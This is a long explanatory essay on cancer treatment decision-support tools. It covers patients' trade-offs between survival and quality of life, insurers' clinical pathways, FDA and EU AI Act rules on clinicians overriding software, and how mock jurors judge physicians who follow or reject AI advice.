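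Even a hospital that followed every patient would struggle to answer the question, because each man receives only one plan. If men did worse after an override, the reason could be that physicians override more often in difficult cases. One solution would be to choose the plan at random when the oncologist prefers one but finds both acceptable, provided the patient agrees. Physicians would first need to state their reasons, so that a man whose oncologist had chosen a plan to protect his damaged bowel, for example, would get that plan and stay out of the trial.

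## Pancreatic and lung cancer: how patients' trade-offs enter the decision

The radiotherapy studies compared plans that oncologists chose, and patients had no part in the comparison. Patients can contribute much more when the options affect how they spend the rest of their lives. For someone with metastatic pancreatic cancer, chemotherapy may add months of life, but it takes up many of the days that remain and can make them miserable. The alternative is supportive care, which relieves symptoms without attacking the tumour.

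### An aid that recommends nothing

*Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* (Graus, Broekman and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid that ten Dutch hospitals gave to 227 patients facing this choice from March 2023 to March 2025. The oncologist first marks the treatments open to the patient on a one-page handout. These usually include supportive care, FOLFIRINOX (an intensive combination of chemotherapy drugs) and a milder combination, nab-paclitaxel with gemcitabine. A website then shows how long patients given each treatment in ordinary practice have lived, what side effects to expect and how much time the treatment takes. It also prompts patients to think about their fitness, their quality of life and what matters most to them. As described, the aid does not calculate anything about the individual patient. The patient and a clinician settle on a treatment at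 a second consultation.

Like a dashboard of similar patients, the aid gives information without recommending a treatment, but oncologists still control which options a patient can consider. For 69 of the 227 patients, oncologists marked only the milder chemotherapy and supportive care, and the patients could not add FOLFIRINOX through the website.

About three-quarters of the patients had a "timeout" before deciding, usually of a few days. Of the 169 who had a timeout, 113 (67%) used the website, compared with 22 of the 58 (38%) without one. Time to think probably made patients more likely to use the website, although oncologists may have offered it mainly to people who had not made up their minds. Some patients who did not use the website had already chosen a treatment, and others expected it to be too confronting.

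### What patients preferred and what they received

After the first consultation, the oncologists recorded the treatment they advised, and 59 patients later recorded their own preference on the website. The patient's preference differed from the oncologist's advice in 22 of the 59 cases (37%, 95% interval 25% to 51%).

| Treatment the patient preferred | Patients | Oncologist preferred another | Received the treatment they preferred |
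|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX | 27 | 2 (7%) | 91% |
| Nab-paclitaxel with gemcitabine | 22 | 11 (50%) | 57% |
| Supportive care only | 10 | 9 (90%) | 44% |

The last column comes from a slightly different set of 58 patients. Among the ten who wanted supportive care, the oncologist preferred FOLFIRINOX for five and the milder chemotherapy for four.

Ten people are very few, and the way the hospitals selected patients made a high figure likely. Graus and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians were unlikely to offer the aid to someone who clearly needed supportive care alone. Most patients who received it therefore had oncologists who favoured chemotherapy, so a patient who wanted none would usually count as disagreeing with her oncologist. Some oncologists may also have named the best chemotherapy for a patient who wanted it, without meaning that she should have it.

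Nobody recorded what patients wanted before they used the aid, so the 37% rate of disagreement does not show that the aid caused it. Graus and colleagues point out that only 3% of the clinicians surveyed beforehand expected patients to depart from the clinician's preference more often. But those clinicians were predicting a change, which the study did not measure.

Every patient whose oncologist preferred supportive care received it, but fewer than half of the patients who preferred it themselves did. Since anyone can refuse chemotherapy, the others must have agreed to it in the end. They may have changed their minds after a useful second conversation, or they may have given in. Tamirisa, Goodwin and colleagues (2017), in *Patient and physician views of shared decision making in cancer*, quote a 75-year-old American woman with pancreatic cancer who did not feel she could refuse: "everyone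 advised the chemo so I knew I had to have the chemo."

When the Dutch oncologists preferred FOLFIRINOX, about a third of patients received a different treatment. Some of those patients probably chose a gentler one, and others may have become too ill for FOLFIRINOX while they were deciding.

### How many months would make up for the side effects

The disagreements mostly involved patients who wanted less treatment, but nearly half of the 59 patients wanted the most intensive option. A larger Dutch survey suggests that many people with pancreatic cancer put survival first. In *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)*, Lansbergen, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked 165 people with early-stage disease and 62 with late-stage disease to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical treatments and basic care. The treatments differed in life expectancy, daily functioning, stomach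 and bowel complaints, the risk of complications requiring a hospital stay, and the number of hospital visits.

Both groups strongly preferred treatment to basic care, even though some of the hypothetical treatments added only a month or two of life. In the late-stage group, life expectancy had 4.6 times as much influence on people's choices as stomach and bowel complaints, the next most important feature. The number of visits had no clear effect.

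This method, a discrete choice experiment, uses people's choices to estimate how many points each feature of a treatment is worth to them. The points can then be converted into time:

extra months needed = points lost to side effects ÷ points gained per extra month of life

For late-stage disease, the published estimates give these results.

| Change for the worse | Extra months needed |
|---|---|
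| Stomach and bowel complaints get slightly worse instead of clearly better | 1.9 |
| Daily functioning slightly declines instead of slightly improving | 1.2 |
| 30% risk of a complication requiring a hospital stay, instead of none | 1.6 |
| All three | 4.7 |

Lansbergen and colleagues report the total of 4.7 months as the time a treatment must add for its side effects to be acceptable. The figure is high partly because it compares the worst treatment in the survey with one that makes patients feel better. By a rough calculation from the same estimates, the same side effects would require only about 2.8 extra months when compared with a treatment that leaves symptoms and functioning unchanged and causes no hospital admissions.

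These are averages, and the respondents differed significantly in how strongly they preferred treatment to basic care. Most had already been treated and had lived long enough to take the survey. In the Netherlands, most people with pancreatic cancer receive no treatment against the tumour, some because they are too frail and some because they do not want it. The survey shows that an oncologist should not assume that a patient with a poor prognosis wants comfort above all, but it probably overstates how many such patients would choose chemotherapy.

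### Lung cancer: few patients depart from the advice

Ankolekar, van der Heijden and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician perspectives on clinical decision support systems in lung cancer*, looked at what patients did after a tumour board advised a treatment. They traced 257 people whom boards had advised in 2014 and 2015 to have radiotherapy intended to cure, with or without chemotherapy, and who were then treated at one Dutch radiotherapy clinic.

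Twenty-eight of the 257 patients (10.9%) had a different treatment from the one the board advised. Medical problems, such as a growing tumour or declining fitness, explained 13 of these cases, and patients' preferences explained 14. Two of the 14 patients wanted more intensive treatment and 12 wanted less. Of those 12, eight had radiotherapy without the chemotherapy, three had the two treatments one after the other instead of together, and one had both at a lower dose.

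Only about 5% of the lung patients chose to depart from the board's advice, compared with the 37% of pancreatic patients who disagreed with their oncologist. The gap is less surprising because the lung researchers counted the treatments people received, so a patient who would have preferred to skip chemotherapy but had it anyway counts as following the advice. Ankolekar and colleagues cite a study of early-stage lung cancer in which 49% of patients preferred a different treatment from the one they received. Their own figures also exclude anyone who refused radiotherapy and never came to the clinic.

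Patients who didn't follow the advice lived about as long as those who did (24.6 months on average, compared with 23.2). This is weak evidence that gentler treatment is safe, because the group that didn't follow it had only 28 people, and nearly half of them had changed treatment for medical reasons.

In early 2017, the researchers also interviewed nine lung-cancer clinicians from six Dutch clinics. Seven liked the idea of decision-support tools, but they had many doubts about using them. Three thought guidelines usually settled which treatment was best, so a prediction would seldom change anything. Three distrusted models that nobody had tested on large groups at other hospitals. One complained of having to enter 13 variables, and another said a figure such as a 45% chance of survival was no use to a patient.

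That last complaint is fair if the patient sees only one number. A patient who learns that the chance is 45% with chemotherapy and 38% without it can weigh the two options, even though both figures are discouraging. The models would still have to be accurate enough to predict that difference, so the doubt about testing remains.

One clinician also said that a 30% risk of difficulty swallowing would not change the treatment, because the problem is temporary. This clinician was judging what the patient should put up with. When the aim is a cure, most patients might well accept some weeks of trouble for a chance of many more years, but the judgement becomes harder to defend as life expectancy shortens. Someone with pancreatic cancer may have nine months left, and two bad months would be a large part of that time.

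### Eleven months or eight and a half

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer is choosing between two treatments. Treatment A would give her 11 months on average and treatment B would give her 8.5, but A would make her feel much worse. A quality weight rates quality of life on a scale from 0 (no better than being dead) to 1 (full health). She rates life on A at 0.6 and life on B at 0.8.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
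|---|---|---|
| Expected survival | 11 months | 8.5 months |
| Her quality weight | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Survival × weight | 6.6 | 6.8 |

A tool that ranks treatments by survival recommends A, but by the patient's own weights, B is slightly better. The two are equal when her weight for A is 6.8 ÷ 11, or about 0.62, and above that A is better. Hardly anyone could say whether a month of nausea and exhaustion is worth 0.60 or 0.63 of a healthy one, so a tool that displayed only "B recommended" would present a near tie as firm advice.

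The calculation also leaves out the timing of events, such as the birth Alice hoped to live to see. If this woman's daughter is getting married in six weeks and A is hardest at the start, she may prefer B, even if she would rate A higher over the whole period.

Averages hide the range of outcomes too. A's average of 11 months could mean that nine patients in ten live for eight months and the tenth lives for 38. Someone who badly wants a chance of three more years might take A despite its lower score, while someone who dreads a gamble might not. The weights also don't cover everything people care about. Respondents to the pancreatic survey said it left out pain, their state of mind, their relationship with the physician and the chance of a cure.

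### Putting the weights inside the model

One option is to enter her preferences before the tool ranks the treatments. The tool would then recommend B to her and A to someone who rated life on A at 0.7. It could also show that the recommendation changes at a rating of 0.62, so that she and her oncologist know how close the decision is and can discuss what life on A would be like.

Entering preferences first would also bring them into the tumour board's meeting. All eight physicians Tamirisa and colleagues interviewed in Texas used a tumour board to plan care, but only one mentioned discussing patients' preferences there. A physician who wanted to override the tool could see whether she disagreed with its prediction or with the preference weights, and each disagreement would call for a different conversation.

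A developer could set the weights using averages from a survey like the Dutch one, but the tool would then treat every patient as the average patient, and the survey found that patients differ. The weights would also mainly reflect people who are comfortable with surveys. In the early-stage group, 60% of those who never started the choices had only a primary or lower vocational education, compared with 21% of those who made at least one choice. Of the late-stage patients who took part, 45% found the survey at least a little difficult to complete.

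Asking each patient how she weighs the trade-offs avoids relying on averages, but it demands a lot of someone who has just learned that she is dying. Her answer may also change after her first round of chemotherapy, so she would need to be able to revise it.

Weights can also be unfair. Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, discuss a model that predicts quality of life after stroke treatment. Including the patient's postcode might make it more accurate, because patients from poorer areas tend to have a worse quality of life afterwards. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who was worth treating would disadvantage these patients further.

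Something similar can happen when a tool compares two treatments for one person. Suppose a patient's weights are 0.65 for treatment A and 0.8 for treatment B, and A scores 7.15 to B's 6.8. If bad housing or a disability lowers both weights by 0.2, B scores 5.1 and A scores 4.95. The tool now recommends B, which gives her a shorter life, although the treatments and their side effects have not changed. She may well disagree, since people with hard lives do not necessarily want shorter ones.

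### Showing the outcomes side by side

The tool could instead predict several outcomes for each treatment and leave the weighing to the patient. 4D PICTURE, a five-year European project on breast cancer, prostate cancer and melanoma, takes this approach. *Improving shared decision-making about cancer treatment through design-based data-driven decision-support tools* (Rietjens, Griffioen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's plans. The researchers have access to data on about 186,000 people with breast cancer, 34,000 with prostate cancer and 17,000 with melanoma, and intend to predict survival and quality of life with and without particular treatments. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the aim is "not to tell patients what to choose".

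The woman in the example would see the two options side by side, 11 months with more sickness or 8.5 months with less. She would not need to express her feelings as a number, and she could take the wedding into account without telling the software about it. Ankolekar and colleagues also favour this kind of display for lung cancer.

A tool called Source already works this way for cancer of the oesophagus and stomach. *Informing Patients With Esophagogastric Cancer About Treatment Outcomes* explains that it predicts a patient's chance of survival up to two years after diagnosis and compares treatments. It needs nine variables for stomach cancer and 13 for oesophageal cancer, the same number the Dutch lung clinician complained about. Its developers designed it for use with a clinician, partly because patients using it alone at home might misunderstand the results or have nobody to support them.

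Some predictions in such a display are more personalised than others. *Effect of a prediction tool and communication skills training*, a report on a trial of Source, describes Source's figures for survival and surgical complications as personalised, but those for side effects and quality of life only as evidence-based. A patient could easily assume that all the figures were personalised to her. Rietjens and colleagues point out that models that predict quality of life are rare. Models that predict the benefit of a treatment need larger samples and more assumptions than those that predict survival alone.

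Even without a recommendation, a tool reflects its developers' values, because they choose which outcomes to show. They also cannot show an outcome that nobody measured. Bak and colleagues add that the number and order of the options affect what people choose, because people tend to divide their attention equally among them. If a screen for pancreatic cancer lists FOLFIRINOX, the milder chemotherapy and supportive care together, supportive care gets a third of the attention. If the screen first asks whether the patient wants chemotherapy at all, and only then which kind, supportive care gets half. Neither layout is neutral, but developers could test both to see whether the choices change.

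Some patients also want more help than a table of outcomes provides. Most of the 20 patients in Texas wanted an active part in the decision, but they also wanted their physician's recommendation, including what the physician would choose for a relative. Physicians were often reluctant to make a recommendation, and one who had tried it long ago said the patient had not liked it. Patients who asked for advice and got only data could feel frustrated, and a well-designed screen could make this worse by giving the physician an excuse not to advise them.

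Source lets clinicians adjust how much each patient sees, which helps those who are overwhelmed or do not want to hear a survival figure. It also lets a clinician who favours chemotherapy leave out the part about quality of life.

### Talking about preferences after the output

The last option is for the physician to discuss preferences with the patient after the tool has made its prediction or recommendation. This requires no new model and can cover anything the patient cares about, including things no developer would think of. Many patients in Texas also seemed to want a recommendation from a physician who had first listened to them. For example, a physician can explain that the software recommends treatment A because it counts only survival, ask what the patient hopes to do in the coming year, and then recommend treatment B.

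But patients often struggle to say what they value. Bak and colleagues write that they may need probing questions, several conversations or examples. For this reason, 4D PICTURE also plans a separate conversation tool based on the Metaphor Menu, a collection of ways people with cancer have described their illness. The researchers intend to extend it by analysing patients' posts on blogs and forums. A patient who cannot answer "How do you weigh quality of life against length of life?" may recognise herself in what another patient has written. Rietjens and colleagues acknowledge that people who write online are not typical of all patients, so some may find nothing that fits.

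A more serious weakness is that the conversation starts after the tool has ranked A first. By then, the board may have endorsed A and the oncologist may have told the patient so. Rietjens and colleagues report that some oncologists consult decision-support tools on their own before a consultation, or use them to convince patients. A conversation that begins this way is likely to be about why the patient should accept A.

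It would be better to have part of the conversation before anyone looks at the output. The patient could say what she most wants and fears, see the predicted outcomes side by side, and then hear a recommendation that takes both into account. At the end, the weights could be used to check whether a small change in how she feels about A would change the recommendation. This takes longer than a single consultation usually allows, but the Dutch hospitals gave most of their pancreatic cancer patients a few days and a second appointment.

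### When the physician guesses wrong

Without such a conversation, whether an override serves the patient depends on how well the physician guesses her preferences. Suppose the oncologist sees the recommendation for A, assumes that a woman of her age would rather be comfortable, and recommends B. If the patient would rate life on A at 0.7, A scores 7.7 for her against B's 6.8, and she loses 2.5 months that she wanted because of the override. In the records, the physician would appear to have put her wishes ahead of the software's recommendation.

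In *Clinician and cancer patient views on patient participation in treatment decision-making*, Pieterse, Baas-Thijssen and colleagues (2008) interviewed 70 people who had recovered from rectal cancer and 60 oncologists. They found that 88% of the patients and 87% of the oncologists did not think clinicians can always accurately weigh quality of life against length of life for an individual patient.

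Those are opinions, and the interviewers did not test how well any oncologist knew a patient's values. Pieterse and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that clinicians judge patients' values inaccurately. The pancreatic cancer researchers cite evidence that oncologists tend to overestimate how much patients want life-prolonging treatment and underestimate how much they want comfort. If so, oncologists who override a tool on a patient's behalf may often choose more treatment than the patient would.

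Patients and oncologists also explained the problem differently. Patients more often said that people differ from one another, while oncologists more often said that patients need to make their values known (35% of oncologists' explanations, compared with 10% of patients'). Oncologists who expect patients to raise their values themselves may learn little from patients who expect to be asked.

Pieterse and colleagues then described an additional treatment that would cure another 1% to 5% of patients but carried a real risk of side effects. About one oncologist in six would not mention it. The rest would discuss it before prescribing it, but nearly half of them would not tell the patient the chances of benefit and harm. Patients differ on whether a 5% better chance of a cure is worth the side effects, and those who never hear the figure cannot tell their oncologist whether they would accept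 that trade-off.

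## Insurers' pathways and the law: who may depart from a recommendation, and at what cost

An oncologist who knows what her patient wants may still need approval to provide it, which in the United States often comes from the patient's insurer. Many insurers and hospitals there promote clinical pathways, short lists of preferred regimens for particular types and stages of cancer that specify the drugs, doses and schedules. Guidelines cover all the treatments with good evidence, and pathways select a few of these, partly to control costs. Hospitals often build their pathways into the electronic health record, where they work as simple decision-support tools.

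### How an oncologist leaves a pathway

How hard it is to depart from a pathway depends on who runs it. According to *Payer-Led Clinical Pathways in Oncology* (Norden, 2026), committees of practising oncologists write hospitals' pathways, which usually appear on screen as the doctor orders treatment. Insurers tend to enforce theirs through prior authorization, which requires the practice to get approval before treating the patient. Norden recommends that insurers rely on national guidelines instead of their own pathways. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he is chief medical officer of OncoHealth, a company that advises insurers.

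Suppose an insurer prefers a drug that can damage the nerves in the hands, and an oncologist wants a different one because her patient is a violinist. The practice has to request the second drug and explain why. A doctor working for the insurer may phone the oncologist to discuss the request before the insurer decides, and treatment may have to wait until then.

The insurer Cigna and its partner eviCore used such calls in a programme that began in 2021. According to *Oncology Pathways Drive Adoption of High-Quality Treatment Regimens*, the calls led doctors to switch their requests to regimens on the pathway. Some doctors probably learned of a cheaper drug that was just as good. Others may have given in so that treatment could start. The insurer's figures would not distinguish between the two groups.

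Departing from a pathway can also cost the practice money. AJMC, a managed-care publication, reports that insurers have offered higher payments, case management fees and a share of any savings to practices that follow pathways. An older AJMC article, *Clinical Pathways*, describes a few organisations that excluded oncologists from their networks for not following the guidelines. Other programmes require a "soft prior authorization" for treatments off the pathway, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Clinical Pathways Impact Treatment Selection*.

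Norden cites a large study of a programme run by the insurer Elevance, which at the time paid practices $350 per patient per month for following its treatment pathways. Even so, only 64% of prescriptions followed the pathways, and the rate declined over time.

Not all of the other 36% were overrides. Insurers' pathways are often not part of the system doctors use to order drugs, so an oncologist may choose a treatment without knowing which one the insurer prefers, and can lose the payment without meaning to override the recommendation.

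### The case for pathways

Some of the variation in cancer care has little to do with patients. Norden cites an almost threefold difference between oncologists near the top and bottom of the range in how intensively they treat patients near death. A patient may therefore have chemotherapy in her last month because of the oncologist she was referred to, rather than because she wanted it. The Danish and Norwegian surgeons similarly complained about treatment that depended on who attended the meeting.

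Pathways can also save money. At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, the cost of a year's care for a patient with metastatic lung cancer fell by about $15,000 after the hospital introduced its pathways, and survival did not change. Norden considers this a modest saving, because a single dose of the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab costs about as much. The study compared patients treated before and after the pathways began, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the saving.

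Cigna and eviCore report that their programme raised the use of preferred regimens by 5.2% over 18 months and saved $24 million, or 13 cents per member per month across roughly ten million members, most of whom did not have cancer. Both companies developed the programme, and their figures measure compliance and cost, not patient outcomes.

The benefits are harder to achieve when every insurer has its own pathway. Two women with the same tumour and the same oncologist may have different preferred regimens because they have different insurance. Norden cites older reports of practices dealing with as many as eight systems at once. Pathways also go out of date quickly, since US regulators issued 54 new cancer approvals in 2025. AJMC's *ASCO Policy Statement on Clinical Pathways in Oncology* reports other objections from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, whose task force found that some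 programmes gave priority to controlling costs, made it harder to use other treatments and did not make clear how they had chosen the preferred ones.

As a compromise, Norden suggests that insurers waive prior authorization for practices that consistently follow evidence-based standards. This would spare most patients a delay, but it could give doctors a new reason not to override a recommendation. If the insurer counts every departure against the practice, an oncologist who departs from the recommendation for the violinist may worry about losing the waiver for all her other patients.

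### Patients who had never heard of pathways

*Cancer Patient Perspectives on the Use of Clinical Pathways and Shared Decision-Making*, published in the *Journal of Clinical Pathways*, describes interviews with 21 Americans who had been diagnosed with cancer one to five years earlier. None knew the term "clinical pathway". Most guessed it meant guidelines from cancer organisations, and nobody suspected insurers might be involved.

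The interviewers first described pathways as evidence-based standards that insurers encourage doctors to follow, designed to give the best outcomes and minimise costs. Most participants liked the idea and hoped it would give everyone, particularly poorer patients, the same standard of care. But 15 of the 21 believed their own treatment had been so good because it went well beyond the standard.

Their view resembles that of the surgeons who wanted standardisation for their colleagues but freedom for themselves. Some of the 15 may well have had unusual cancers. Others may have had ordinary, well-chosen treatment from a doctor who made it feel personal, and patients usually can't tell the difference.

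The interviewers then explained that insurers may pay hospitals or doctors more for using a particular pathway, and opinions changed sharply.

| View of pathways with financial incentives | Participants (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Would lose at least some trust in a provider who used one | 18 (86%) |
| The treatment would not be the best one under the guidelines | 16 (76%) |
| The doctor may put the organisation's or insurer's interests first | 15 (71%) |

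The second belief goes further than the evidence. An insurer may pay doctors a bonus for choosing the cheaper of two equally effective drugs, and the patient then loses nothing and may save money. But her loss of trust is reasonable even if the recommendation is correct, because she cannot easily check that the drugs are equally effective and has just learned that her doctor earns more by recommending one of them.

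The participants were mostly White, female and highly educated, and all came through one support organisation's networks. The interviewers did not say how large the payments were or whether the doctor could still choose another drug. Some participants might have worried less about a small payment that left the doctor free to choose. The study recommends that clinicians be more open about pathways and incentives, which would at least let a patient ask whether her doctor had considered anything else.

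### California's limit on insurers' software

An oncologist may be unable to override the software an insurer uses to review requests, because it is not her own. Under California's SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, software may help a health plan review a request, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment is unnecessary, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

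The law also forbids the software from relying solely on data about a group. An insurer could not use a program to refuse a patient an operation simply because similar patients had done badly. Such refusals are one of the dangers of making treatment conditional on a dashboard's output.

But a human reviewer can also rely too much on the algorithm. A doctor with many files to review, each marked "not medically necessary" at the top, may agree with nearly all of them. SB 1120 also does not stop insurers from paying oncologists to follow a pathway. It applies only to plans that California regulates, so it leaves out many people whose employers pay for their care directly.

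### The American test: can the clinician check the recommendation?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support tools by changing the definition of a device. To qualify, a tool must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as genetic sequences;
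- it works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a published study;
- it supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations;
- the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

On 6 January 2026 the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions, and on 29 January it issued a slightly corrected version. To meet the fourth condition, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers state which patients the tool is for and what information it needs. They should explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients. The output should point out anything missing from the patient's record. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in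 other ways.

Several of the agency's examples concern cancer.

| Software | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks chemotherapy drugs using clinical studies, and provides the studies | No | The clinician can review the basis |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without properly disclosing what information it used | Yes | The clinician cannot review the basis |
| Lists lung-cancer drugs after a clinician enters a mutation found by an authorised test | No, if its basis is open to review | It uses a test result |
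| Recommends drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants | Yes | It analyses a genetic pattern |
| Plans radiotherapy from scans | Yes | It analyses images and directs treatment |

The developers of the mammogram software trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still fails because they did not tell clinicians how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which facts about the patient most influenced the advice. A physician needs this information to judge whether the model can handle an unusual patient.

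The test determines only whether the agency oversees the software. A physician may override the software even when it counts as a device. This division of labour is sensible because the regulator does more of the checking when the physician cannot do it.

Before 2026, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt from FDA regulation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now also intends not to regulate a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant to support planning and shared decision-making. AID-SURG does something similar for bowel surgery.

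The words "only one option" matter for preference-sensitive decisions. Both treatments were appropriate for the woman choosing between 11 months with more sickness and 8.5 months with less. A tool that showed her oncologist only the treatment with longer survival would be directing treatment and would remain a device. A tool that ranked both could still be exempt, even if it ranked them by survival alone, as long as the oncologist could see how it did so.

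Doctors also may not review a recommendation even when they can. The chemotherapy tool in the table comes with full reports of the studies behind it, but a busy oncologist may not open them. Pálfi and colleagues found with their GPs that an explanation does not necessarily change how doctors use a tool. The FDA considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions does not meet the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

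The exemption covers only software for health professionals. A tool that gives recommendations directly to patients or caregivers is a device, although other FDA policies may exempt low-risk tools from enforcement. Covington notes that the revision adds nothing about tools for patients or caregivers.

### The European right to disregard an output

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about overriding. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 14*), those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

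Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. A program that prevented a surgeon from changing the risk group it had calculated would plainly break it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article forbids a hospital from questioning a surgeon about every override, or an insurer from paying less when she makes one. The clinicians who tried AID-SURG wanted to be able to disagree without repercussions, a protection Article 14 does not provide.

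It does not yet apply to medical devices either. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. A table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, shows that the date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives 2 August 2028 for the full roll-out of the main provisions. The duties will cover software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Until then, Europe's existing device rules apply.

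Article 14 gives the people who oversee the system the power to override it. Patients get no direct rights under the article, so a patient cannot use it to demand that her oncologist depart from a recommendation or to find out whether the system made one.

Another provision, Article 86, does give people a right to an explanation of AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But it covers only the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, and medical devices fall under a different annex (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). Annex III includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation from an authority that used AI to find her ineligible for treatment, but not from a hospital whose software had advised against it. AlgoSoc, a research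 programme on algorithms and society, adds that Article 86 matters only where EU data-protection law does not already provide an explanation.

Patients still have their ordinary rights to information and to refuse treatment. These rights are more useful to patients who know to ask about the software, but the American interviews showed that patients may not suspect that anyone other than their doctor has influenced the choice.

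### How mock jurors judge the physician

Physicians also have to consider what would happen in court. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a physician who received a treatment recommendation from AI. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants judged the physician's liability.

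| Physician's decision | Agrees with the AI | Agrees with usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects standard advice | No | No |
| Accepts nonstandard advice | Yes | No |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | No | Yes |

Participants judged the physician who accepted standard advice less harshly than the one who rejected it. When the advice was nonstandard, they did not similarly favor the physician who rejected it. A simple explanation is that people gave the physician some credit for agreeing with the AI and some for following usual practice. The physician in the second row gets neither kind of credit, and those in the third and fourth rows get one each.

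Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law is unlikely to discourage physicians from using AI and may encourage them to use it. That is good for developers, but less so for patients who do not fit the model. Their physicians are often in the second row, because the software recommends what suits most people and the physician chooses something else. The violinist's oncologist would be there too if the software had recommended the standard drug and her patient had done badly on the other one.

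A more recent experiment suggests that the software can make a physician look worse even when she does nothing unusual. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had spotted it than if AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect, presumably because they could see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a warning.

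Participants in experiments like these decide from a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues also did not test a case in which the physician rejected the advice because the patient asked her to. Jurors might be much more forgiving if they knew that the violinist had understood the risk and chosen it.

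### When following is the safer choice

Fear of a lawsuit can discourage a physician from overriding a recommendation even when she believes an override would be better for her patient. Suppose software recommends the standard treatment, and she correctly thinks another would cause less harm. If jurors are twice as likely to blame her for harm that follows an override, overriding may still increase her risk of being held liable.

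| Invented example | Follows the software | Overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 20 | 15 |
| Chance that she is held liable for each harm | 10% | 20% |
| Expected findings against her | 2 | 3 |

Overriding spares five patients from harm but adds one finding against the physician. Her own legal risk would fall only if she cut the number of harmed patients from 20 to below ten. Her decision also depends on what she thinks a jury would do, and she may overestimate the danger.

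The doctor also has other reasons to follow the recommendation. If she does, she avoids the request to the insurer, the phone call and the loss of a bonus. If she overrides it, there may be a record of that, as in the planned Danish trial. She could therefore have every right to override under Article 14 and still hardly ever use it.

Good records can help the doctor, however. A note could record that the patient plays the violin, discussed both drugs with the doctor and chose the one less likely to damage her hands. This would help show that the decision was careful and give the insurer's reviewer a reason to approve the request. Hospitals could help by recording how often the software is wrong, since the radiology experiment suggests that such figures affect how jurors judge a disagreement.

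It is difficult to measure how often fear changes a physician's decision, because a physician who follows the tool out of caution could look the same in a hospital's records as one who trusts it.
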